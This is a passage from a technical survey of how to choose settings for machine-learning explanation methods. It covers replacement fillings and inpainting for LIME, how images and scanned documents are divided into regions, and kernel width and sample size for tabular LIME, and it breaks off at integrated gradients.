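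One way to reduce the bias without finding a better colour is to use a vision transformer, a type of classifier that cuts the image into squares and processes them as a set of tokens. It can run with some of the tokens missing. When Jain and colleagues removed the tokens for the hidden squares, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. The user then doesn't have to choose a replacement, but this works only for models of this type. Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out. This made LIME's explanations clearly better than random ones, but they explain the retrained model rather than the one the user started with.

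In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose a correction that takes less computation. Their motivating example is a brain-scan classifier that changes its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when someone masks irrelevant tissue and leaves the tumour visible. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear transformation to its output scores, so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the classifier's prediction for the intact one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input hidden, because the bias grows with that fraction. Across medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, and on the brain scans it improved LIME's rankings. However, the correction works only on the final scores, so it cannot recover evidence that the classifier lost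 before producing them. They also found that better replacements for the hidden input helped inconsistently, but for images they tested a mean colour, not generated content.

### Filling the gap with generated content

Image-generating models called inpainters can fill a hole with content that fits its surroundings. In 2019 Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter called DeepFill to LIME and named the result LIME-G. To test how well different fillings removed an object, they obscured or replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and measured how often a classifier still identified the species correctly. Its accuracy was 92% on the originals, 26% with the bird blurred, 13% with it greyed out, and 9% with it inpainted. Random noise lowered accuracy the most, to 4%, but left an obviously damaged picture. The bird's silhouette remained visible in every version except the inpainted one.

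LIME-G's explanations were slightly better than LIME's on two of three scores. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the heatmaps to draw a box around the main object, the error rate was 28.1% with LIME and 26.6% with LIME-G. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117. This is the stronger evidence because the deletion test overwrites pixels with a constant, which should, if anything, have favoured ordinary LIME. The two methods tied on the third score, which Lindl and colleagues also used later.

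Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, returned to the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and called their version LILI. They first tried eight simpler, fixed replacements on a photograph of a band-aid: the mean colour of the region, of the whole image and of the neighbouring regions; black; the median colour of the pixels along the image's border and of the regions there; and two further medians computed from region averages. LILI made the band-aid the most important region, but none of the eight did. They suggest that fixed colours fail when the colour resembles the region, as skin tones resemble a band-aid, or when the region's outline reveals what was in it. They chose the photograph because default LIME fails on it, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

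Their broader comparison used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the classifier InceptionV3:

| Measure | LIME (mean colour) | LIME-G (DeepFill) | LILI (LaMa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of altered copies, FID (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Explanation quality, saliency score (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 | −1.77 |
| Agreement between reruns (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
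| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images by the activations they produce near the end of an InceptionV3 network. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered copies. InceptionV3 was also the classifier they were explaining, so a low score means that the copies and the real photographs produced fairly similar activations in that classifier. The older inpainter scored worse than a plain mean colour, probably because LIME hides about half of the image at once. Agarwal and Nguyen had already seen DeepFill fail when it had to fill in large surroundings from a small visible area, as when it was given only a bird and covered the background with feathers and beaks.

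The saliency score tests whether a small part of the image is enough for the classifier. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-ranked regions, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it:

$$s = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p ,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the original class. A small rectangle that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. Because the test crops the image and puts nothing in place of what it removes, it doesn't build in a preference for any of the replacements. LILI's best version scored −1.82, which is 0.19 below LIME. A gap of that size corresponds to a rectangle about a sixth smaller at the same probability. This is a modest gain on 100 photographs, given that the middle half of the scores for each method spans more than a full point.

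To test whether reruns agree, Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times with fresh random copies and compared the rankings of the top ten regions. Ordinary LIME was the most stable. Agarwal and Nguyen had instead found LIME-G more stable than LIME. However, the two experiments used different classifiers, numbers of copies, measures of agreement and replacements for LIME, which was filled with grey in Agarwal and Nguyen's study. Lindl and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to inpainting, because the content an inpainter puts into a region depends on which other regions are hidden, while a mean colour is the same in every copy.

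### When the inpainter puts the object back

Inpainting can also fail by restoring the object it was meant to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the hidden region covered all but the thin rims of three rose hips. LaMa used those rims to paint the rose hips back in, and the classifier remained confident. Because the replacement looks like the original, LIME would assign the rose hips little importance.

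Lindl and colleagues' remedy is to enlarge every hidden region by a margin of $m$ pixels so that no rim survives. With a margin of 8 pixels, the fruit disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But the margin is another setting to choose. Of the values they tried (0, 3, 5 and 8), LaMa got its best average saliency score at 3 and DeepFill at 8, and the scores didn't rise or fall steadily as the margin grew. They compared the margins on the same 100 photographs they used to compare the methods, so LILI's figure of −1.82, at a margin of 3, probably overstates its performance a little.

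The margin also changes what a coefficient measures, because enlarged regions overlap and hiding one hides the edges of its neighbours. The effect can be large. InceptionV3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 regions in a typical photograph, so an average region is about the size of a square 39 pixels wide. A margin of 3 pixels increases that square's area by about a third, and a margin of 8 pixels about doubles it.

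Restoration also makes the realism scores harder to interpret. An inpainter that reproduced every hidden region perfectly would get an excellent FID, but its copies would match the original image, so LIME would have nothing to measure. A low FID shows that the altered copies look natural, but someone still has to check that the objects are gone.

The explanation also depends on what the inpainter has learned. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), which avoids generated content by training classifiers to work from partial inputs, warns that an incorrect model of the data distribution leads to incorrect explanations. The error is hardest to notice when the inpainter and the classifier share it. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a certain fish includes an angler's hands, and the classifier has come to rely on the hands. An inpainter trained on the same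 photographs may fill a gap beneath the fish with hands. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the shortcut gets a coefficient near zero. Agarwal and Nguyen used ready-made classifiers and inpainters that had learned from the same collections of photographs. Lindl and colleagues' inpainter had learned from photographs of places and of celebrities' faces, which makes a shared bias less likely. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) observes that filled-in content can also carry extra information about the class.

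These objections lose some of their force once the user understands that inpainting compares a region with what its surroundings would lead one to expect. A coefficient near zero means that the region adds little to what the rest of the image implies. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the region. Inpainting alone is therefore not a reliable way to look for shortcuts, because the surroundings often predict them.

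### Dividing the image

The best evidence on regions comes from scanned documents, where LIME's default division works worst. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort scans into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift, LIME's default, with SLIC, which also groups pixels by colour and position but gives more compact patches. Both were designed for photographs, and on a page of text they cut across lines and columns. The study also tested the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain grid, and combinations of the two.

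| Division | Consistency | Insertion | Deletion | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.571 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.244 |
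| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.285 |

Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs with new random copies, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear fit accounts for. Higher is better for every column except deletion. Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores and nearly the best scores on the other two measures.

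Quickshift's deletion and insertion scores are almost equal, which suggests that the classifier's confidence is near zero for most partly masked pages, regardless of the order in which regions are hidden or revealed. Its low deletion score may therefore not mean that it found the important regions. Missingness bias would produce this pattern. Telnoff and colleagues filled every hidden region with black, which adds a dark block to a white page, whereas white would have looked like blank paper.

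The text boxes also revealed a flaw in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that differ by document type. Earlier studies had found that classifiers learn to predict the type from the code and become less accurate when it is obscured. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them. In those 15, LIME with SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions only 5 times, and the code's average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

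Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the surrounding background, which dilutes the code's importance. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector suggests a different cause. There, a region that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 however much background it also contains, because hiding the region still hides the shape. Splitting the shape across regions lowers the coefficients, and in one of Telnoff and colleagues' illustrations SLIC did spread the code over several patches. Merging would still make the explanation harder to read, since a highlighted patch of mostly blank paper doesn't show where the code is. The count of 15 is drawn only from documents where text boxes succeeded, so it can't show how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed.

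### Whether fewer regions explain the gain

A page has fewer text boxes than quickshift patches, and LIME estimates a few coefficients more reliably than many from the same number of copies. This seems to account for most of the gain in consistency. The most consistent division was the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the content of the page. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the text boxes and cut the rest of the page into smaller and smaller cells, consistency fell steadily and ended below SLIC's. A user can also increase consistency by using more copies, so consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer one division to another.

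The number of regions explains less of the insertion and deletion scores. Text boxes clearly beat the 4 × 4 grid on both, despite being slightly less consistent. More surprisingly, adding a single region for the rest of the page cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359, the worst in the table. Having one more region can't explain changes that large. The likelier reason is that the added region lets LIME blacken all the margins and blank paper at once, which takes the image far from anything in the classifier's training data. With text boxes alone, those areas are never hidden, so the image always looks something like a page. If so, part of the apparent advantage of text boxes comes from leaving the margins and blank paper untouched.

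Giving SLIC as many patches as there are text boxes would separate the effect of what the patches contain from the effect of how many there are. Telnoff and colleagues' results don't include that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from following the page's layout.

The division matters for images as well as documents. In *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested many combinations of how to divide the image, how to sample the regions to hide, whether to soften their edges, and how to compute the attributions. They found that the division and the softening affected the quality of the explanations more than the attribution method did. A user with limited time would therefore do better to examine the regions than to try another perturbation-based attribution method.

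No automatic division suits every image. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) list cases where colour doesn't reliably separate objects, such as zebra stripes, a partly hidden car, and X-rays in which neighbouring organs have nearly the same brightness. Their tool lets the user draw regions or upload an outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. It then subdivides the areas inside and outside that boundary separately, so that no region crosses the boundary.

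The tool also lets the user change only one property of a region. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier that had labelled an image as a mole with 55% probability. After they recoloured the lesion, the classifier labelled it a benign keratosis with 99.8% probability. Hiding the whole lesion could not have isolated this dependence on colour. But when people draw regions by hand, they outline what they already think is important. Someone who outlined the tables and headings of an invoice might never have given the identification code its own region.

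### A procedure for choosing

A user with a particular question, such as whether a document classifier relies on identification codes, can apply these results in the following steps.

1. Write the question as a comparison between two images. "Does the code matter?" becomes "What would the classifier output if this page had blank paper where the code is?" The second image determines the replacement: here, white. For the role of texture inside a region it would be the region's mean colour, and for the presence of an object in a photograph it would be an inpainted background.

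2. Choose regions that each contain one whole candidate for the answer, and look at the boundaries drawn over the image before running LIME. If an object spans several regions, merge them. Include regions for things that nobody expects to matter, and note any part of the image that LIME will never hide. The number of regions can then be as small as these requirements allow.

3. Look at twenty or so altered copies along with the classifier's predictions for them. If the predictions pile up in a few unrelated classes, the classifier is reacting to the replacement. Dropping tokens, if the model is a vision transformer, or switching to a more natural filling may help.

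4. Check that hiding removes what it should and nothing else. Hide the whole object and see whether the classifier still names it, as Agarwal and Nguyen did with birds. If it does, look for surviving rims or an inpainter that has put the object back. Then hide something irrelevant of about the same size, which should leave the output almost unchanged.

5. Repeat the explanation with a change that should not affect the answer: a slightly different shade, a margin a few pixels wider, or another inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to compare how people and AI models describe them, regenerated all its images with a second inpainter of a different type and found that its main results held. If the top regions change, report both versions.

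6. Test the top-ranked region directly by altering it alone in the otherwise intact image. For the document classifier, that means whiting out the code on a set of pages and counting how many predictions change. This takes one run of the model per page and doesn't depend on LIME's linear fit or its kernel width.

The user should settle the first two steps before seeing any explanation, so that the look of a heatmap doesn't influence the choice.

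## Choosing LIME's neighbourhood width and number of samples

LIME also explains predictions from tables of data, such as loan applications with one row per applicant. The hardest setting to choose for tables is the kernel width, which determines how much weight LIME gives to altered rows that differ from the explained row in many columns. The width also affects how many samples LIME needs, because a narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on a few of them.

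### How LIME explains a row of a table

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default version for numerical columns, or features. LIME first divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, so each bin holds about a quarter of the data. To make an altered row, it picks one of the four bins for each feature with equal probability. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, with a mean and spread taken from the training data in that bin. By default it makes 5,000 such rows. It draws each feature independently, so a row can combine a height and a weight that never occur together in real people.

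LIME then reduces every altered row to zeros and ones. The entry $z_{i,j}$ is 1 if feature $j$ of row $i$ landed in the same bin as in the explained row, and 0 otherwise. The weight of the row is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(\frac{-k_i}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the number of features that landed in a different bin and $\nu$ is the kernel width. Finally LIME fits a weighted ridge regression, as it does for images. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of, say, "income between 30,000 and 45,000" and not of income in general. The weight ignores how far a value has moved. A value just across a bin boundary counts as changed, while one at the far end of the same bin does not, and any two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise.

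According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the default width is $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ features. It depends only on $d$, so a nearly linear model and a very irregular one get the same width, and adding a feature that the model never uses widens the neighbourhood. A row in which every feature has changed still has a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, so the kernel favours nearby rows only slightly.

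Published accounts disagree about the default width. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$ and describes this as too large to be truly local, while *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives a constant 0.75. The kernel formulas also differ, as they do for images, and one paper doesn't square the width, so users should check both the value and the formula in the code they are running.

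### What the width does to a coefficient

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples and no ridge penalty, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = c^{-d}\left\{\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x)] - \frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)]\right\}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right)w, \qquad w = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)} .$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins per feature, $f(x)$ is the model's output for a random altered row, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such rows. A row's weight shrinks by a factor of $w$ for each feature that changes bin.

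The formula simplifies to a difference between two weighted averages: the model's output when feature $j$ is in its original bin, minus its output when feature $j$ is in another bin. In both averages, each of the other features stays in its original bin with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+(p-1)\,w} .$$

For a given number of bins, the width affects the coefficient only through $q$, so it determines how much the coefficient reflects cases in which the other features have changed too.

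A case with two features and two bins each shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model gives these outputs:

| | Feature 2 in its original bin | Feature 2 in the other bin |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 in its original bin | 2 | 0 |
| Feature 1 in the other bin | 1 | 3 |

If feature 2 is unchanged, having feature 1 in its original bin raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of +1. If feature 2 has changed, it lowers the output from 3 to 0, an effect of −3. LIME averages the two effects with weights 1 and $w$:

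$$\beta_1 = \frac{1\cdot 1 + w\cdot(-3)}{1+w} = \frac{1-3w}{1+w} .$$

The same steps give $(2-2w)/(1+w)$ for feature 2. The table below shows both coefficients at several widths, with the $R^2$ of LIME's weighted linear fit:

| Width | Chance that the other feature is unchanged | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | +1 | +2 | Close to 1 |
| 0.38 | 97% | +0.88 | +1.88 | 0.90 |
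| 0.54 | 85% | +0.39 | +1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 75% | 0 | +1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.22 (default) | 58% | −0.67 | +0.33 | 0.13 |
| Very large | 50% | −1 | 0 | 0.20 |

With the default from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, the width would be 1.06 and feature 1's coefficient −0.56.

All these coefficients are correct averages, but they are useful for different questions. Suppose the output is a credit score and the applicant wants to know whether feature 1 is helping. It is, because moving feature 1 alone to the other bin would lower the score from 2 to 1. The default explanation still shows a negative coefficient for feature 1 because it gives substantial weight to applicants whose feature 2 also differs.

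### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

The same thing happens with models trained on real data. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths on a smooth, nonlinear model of wine data, and found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as the width varied. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 80% of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest. When they halved the width from the median distance between records, a fifth of LIME's coefficients changed sign.

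Coefficients can also disappear at very small widths, for a different reason. Garreau and von Luxburg write that every coefficient goes to zero as the width shrinks. Their formula without the ridge penalty does not behave this way, since feature 1's coefficient in the example approaches +1. What drives the software's coefficients to zero is the penalty. With 5,000 altered rows, about 1,250 fall into each of the four combinations of bins, and the default penalty of 1 multiplies the coefficient by

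$$\frac{1250\,w}{1250\,w + 1} .$$

As the width decreases, feature 1's coefficient peaks at about 0.89 near a width of 0.34, then drops to less than 0.01 at 0.2. A zero at a width of 0.67, where two opposite effects cancel out, looks the same in the finished explanation as a zero at 0.2, where the altered rows have too little weight to outweigh the penalty.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue for removing the ridge penalty, because ridge regression helps when data are noisy and LIME's data come straight from the model and contain no noise. However, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that removing it made image explanations with a narrow kernel only slightly more stable, because so few samples had any weight that the regression had no reliable solution.

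Garreau and von Luxburg showed, however, that the width has no effect on LIME's coefficients when the model is linear, because changing one feature has the same effect on the output whatever values the others take. The same holds for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature.

The number of bins can still make LIME's coefficients for a linear model vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with data spread evenly between −10 and 10. Take a feature with the value 1. With four bins, it falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5, and the other three bins average about −0.83. LIME's coefficient is then the model's coefficient times the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the value falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0, and the other four bins also average 0. LIME's coefficient is then zero, however much the model relies on the feature. In their experiment, switching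 from four bins to five made all ten coefficients vanish.

An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), also found that the width could erase a linear model's coefficient. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and the second one disappeared at a width of 0.53. But the paper analysed a version of LIME that weighted altered rows by their actual distance from the explained row, not by the number of changed bins, and a result about the width applies only to the version of LIME that produced it.

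### How many samples a width needs

The number of samples is an estimation setting, so more is always better, but how many are enough depends heavily on the width. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem states a number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy, and the main term of that number grows in proportion to $e^{2/\nu^2}/c^{4d}$. With ten features and four bins, reducing the width from the default to 0.5 multiplies this factor by more than $10^{20}$. Such guarantees usually require far more samples than necessary, and Garreau and von Luxburg acknowledge that theirs is hard to use for widths below 1 with more than about ten features.

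The effective sample size is a more practical guide. It is the number of equally weighted rows that would give an average of about the same precision, and it equals $(\sum_i \pi_i)^2 / \sum_i \pi_i^2$. For ten features with four bins each, LIME's weights imply the following:

| Width | Chance that each other feature is unchanged | Effective rows out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.74 (default) | 26% | 4,960 |
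| 1.00 | 35% | 2,830 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 280 |
| 0.50 | 71% | 3 |
| 0.40 | 88% | Fewer than 1 |

Without any weighting, each feature would stay in its original bin 25% of the time. The default width raises this only to 26%, so LIME's explanation is barely local. It compares rows in which about seven of the other nine features have changed. At a width of 0.5, most of the other features stay the same, but 5,000 sampled rows give only about three effective rows. Matching the 280 effective rows available at 0.67 would take about half a million samples. Narrow widths need so many samples because LIME chooses bins without regard to the width, and the chance that all ten features land in their original bins is about one in a million.

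Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because it avoids the range of widths in which coefficients vanish or behave erratically. This is good advice for getting a reliable estimate, but it works by making the explanation describe the model's average behaviour over the whole table, which someone asking about one applicant may not want.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used LIME settings far from the defaults, with a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per row. Its version of LIME adds bell-curve noise to the row instead of drawing bins, so 200 samples could be enough if the noise is about as small as the width, but far too few if the noise is much larger.

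### Balancing fit against stability

*Green LIME* (2025) points out that choosing the width by hand is circular. A very irregular model needs a narrow kernel, but users can't tell how narrow without knowing the model's shape, and they use LIME because they don't know it. Several methods try to find the width automatically.

Visani and colleagues' method, OptiLIME, relies on a trade-off between fit and stability. It uses a version of LIME without bins, which fits a sloping plane to the model's outputs and weights samples by their distance from the explained row. A narrow kernel covers a small part of the model, which is usually close to flat, so the plane fits well. But the samples with much weight are then close together, so the estimated slope changes from run to run. A wide kernel gives a stable slope but a poor fit.

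Visani and colleagues measured fit by $R^2$ and stability by an index of how well the coefficients agree across repeated runs. They tested the idea on a polynomial fitted to 20 points from the curve $y = x\sin x + 10$. Increasing the width steadily worsened the fit and improved the stability, apart from random variation.

OptiLIME uses this pattern as follows:

1. The user chooses a target fit $\tilde{R}^2$, such as 0.9.
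2. The software runs LIME at several random widths and records the $R^2$ of each run.
3. It gives each width a score. If $R^2$ is at or below the target, the score is $R^2$ itself. If $R^2$ is above the target, the score is $2\tilde{R}^2 - R^2$, so overshooting costs as much as falling short.
4. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for noisy functions, uses the scores so far to pick the next width to try.
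5. After a set number of rounds, the software returns the width with the highest score. If the fit always worsens as the width grows, this is the widest kernel that still meets the target, and therefore the most stable.

For the polynomial, the search tried 20 random widths and 40 refinements and settled near 0.3. Visani and colleagues then applied OptiLIME to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 medical features, using records of 14,407 people. With a target of 0.9, they explained the predictions for two of these people, and each explanation took about two minutes on a laptop. An extra year of age added 3.56 to the risk score of the 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of the 49-year-old. OptiLIME had chosen a narrower kernel for the younger person, probably because the model was less linear there. The two numbers come from neighbourhoods of different sizes, so some of the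 gap between them may be due to the kernel width rather than the difference in age.

The assumed trade-off doesn't always hold. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that a smaller width made the fit worse. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, and for the two wines they plotted, $R^2$ never exceeded about 0.6 at any width. No width would meet a target of 0.9 for these wines, so OptiLIME's score would favour the width with the best fit. In the two-feature example, $R^2$ falls to about 0.12 near a width of 1 and then rises again to 0.20.

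Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, proposes choosing the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients, which is almost the reverse of OptiLIME. He argues that $R^2$ is an unreliable guide because a very narrow kernel can fit almost perfectly when the neighbourhood is little more than the explained row. In one of his simulations, the output rose with a slope of 5 until the feature reached 5 and was flat after that. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Below 0.1 the estimated slope varied wildly between runs, and above 0.7 LIME averaged over both parts. In another simulation, on a wavy curve, the estimated slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and 0.64 at a width of 2.

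Kopper's rule and OptiLIME thus start from opposite ends of the range of acceptable widths. The choice between them hardly matters if they lead to similar explanations. If the explanations differ, neither rule includes a reason to prefer its end of the range.

OptiLIME finds the widest neighbourhood in which a linear model meets the user's accuracy target. Besides improving stability, this prevents the user from reading a coefficient as a local slope when the linear model fits badly. But the user's question may not be about accuracy. In the two-feature example, the coefficient for feature 1 is +0.88 with a target of 0.9, +0.39 with a target of 0.5, and zero with a target of 0.25. An applicant who wants to know what happens if only feature 1 changes has no reason to pick one of these targets over another.

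### Letting an optimiser choose the balance

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025), in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, object that OptiLIME's fixed target imposes a rigid trade-off. Their method, AutoLIME, has no target and finds the width by solving one optimisation problem inside another. It uses the kernel

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\kappa\,\lVert z_i - z\rVert^2_{\sigma^{-1}}\right),$$

where $z$ is the input being explained, $z_i$ is a sample, and the distance is scaled by the spread of the samples. A larger $\kappa$ means a narrower neighbourhood.

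The inner problem is ordinary LIME, which finds the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error for a given $\kappa$. The outer problem is to choose $\kappa$. For each value, AutoLIME divides the linear model's errors on all the samples by their own typical size and adds up the Huber loss of the results. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few very large errors don't dominate the total. AutoLIME picks the $\kappa$ with the lowest total.

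Because AutoLIME divides the errors by their typical size, doubling every error would leave the total unchanged, so the method does not directly reward an accurate fit. It favours widths at which most errors are small compared with a few large ones. This suits a linear model that is accurate for nearby samples but not for distant ones. The outer problem also gives every sample equal weight, so the result depends on another setting, how widely the user spreads the samples.

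Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a small neural network that predicts the motion of a simulated unbalanced disk. They explained the network at two angles, one where its behaviour is almost linear and one where it is strongly curved, with 1,000 samples each. AutoLIME set $\kappa$ to 0.256 at the first angle and 3.377 at the second, compared with a standard value of 1. A smaller $\kappa$ means a wider neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood was wider in the almost linear region and narrower in the curved one, as one would hope.

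However, they also spread the samples twice as widely in the curved region. Because the kernel scales distances by that spread, $\kappa$ would have to be four times as large there to keep the same neighbourhood. It is 13 times as large, so only the remaining factor of about 3 narrows the neighbourhood. They report no measurements of stability, and they test only two inputs to one simulated system, which is little evidence that the method works elsewhere.

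Unlike LIME's default, AutoLIME adapts the width to the model's shape. But the user never specifies which changes in the other features should count. This omission may not matter much in the disk example, because engineers often want a linear description that holds around an operating point, but it is the main issue for the loan applicant.

### Drawing samples from the neighbourhood

Another approach is to stop making samples that the kernel will then ignore. Tan and colleagues' GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. Instead of hiding image patches by a fair coin toss and weighting the copies afterwards, one version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability

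$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all copies the same weight, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With unlimited samples this leads to the same explanation as LIME with a kernel of $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden patches. It therefore changes how many samples the user needs without changing what the coefficients mean.

Tan and colleagues explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and measured how much the top 20 patches overlapped between seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME's overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

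That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a method can rank the patches in the same order every time even if its samples provide no information. Tan and colleagues call 0.25 LIME's default width for images, but their formula counts hidden patches, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui describe a default based on cosine distance. For a copy with 10 of its 20 patches hidden, their formula gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$, while the one using cosine distance gives about 0.50. At the width Tan and colleagues used, GLIME-Binomial would hide each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so a few hundred copies would almost certainly all be identical to the original photograph.

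A width of 0.5 is a fairer test because GLIME-Binomial then hides about one patch per copy in a 60-patch image. At that width, with 2,048 samples, LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero and GLIME's was higher.

Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME also draws samples at the scale of the width, but it changes what the explanation measures. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the explained row and weights all samples equally. For images, it fades patches partway towards black instead of replacing them completely. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, so the explanation has a clear meaning even at very small widths, where ordinary LIME breaks down.

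The gradient isn't always useful. A random forest's output is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For such models, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger $\sigma$ or a rule-based explanation. Their method also can't handle text, because a word can't be partly removed. And a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a loan applicant may want to know the effect of moving to a different income band.

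GLIME-Binomial and s-LIME remove the main practical reason for avoiding small neighbourhood widths. The user still has to set the width, but can base the choice on what the width means.

### Choosing the width from the question

For LIME with bins, the formula for $q$ makes it possible to work backwards from the question to the width.

A user who wants to know what would happen if only one feature changed does not need a kernel. They can change that feature alone, run the model on values from each of the other bins, and average the results. This gives the coefficient that LIME would approach at a width near zero, without the sampling problems. A user who wants to know how the feature matters across the whole table can weight all the altered rows equally. Real rows would be better when features are strongly related, because LIME draws each feature's values independently.

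Between these extremes, the user can decide how many of the other features should change on average. If that number is $m$, each one should stay in its bin with probability $q = 1 - m/(d-1)$, and solving for the width gives

$$\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln\frac{(p-1)\,q}{1-q}}} .$$

This works as long as $q$ is greater than $1/p$, the chance of landing in the original bin without weighting. For ten features, four bins and an average of one other feature changing, $q$ is 8/9 and the width is about 0.40, compared with a default of 2.74. With 5,000 rows and a width of 0.40, ordinary LIME would have fewer than one effective row. The user can solve this by applying GLIME's idea to bins, which means keeping each feature in its bin with probability 8/9, otherwise picking one of the other three bins, and giving all rows equal weight. Each feature then changes in about 560 of the 5,000 rows. The user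 can add rows until the coefficients stop changing.

$R^2$ is still useful after the user has chosen the width. A low value means that a feature's effect depends on the other features or varies within the bins, so a single coefficient describes it poorly. In the two-feature example, $R^2$ is 0.13 at the default width. Reporting that feature 1 adds 1 when feature 2 is unchanged and subtracts 3 when feature 2 has changed would be more informative than reporting the average of −0.67.

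## Choosing the reference for gradients, Shapley values and ablations

A reference is what an explanation method compares the actual input or activation with. One example is what LIME puts in a hidden patch. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and ablations inside language models need a reference too. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should be instead.

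### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

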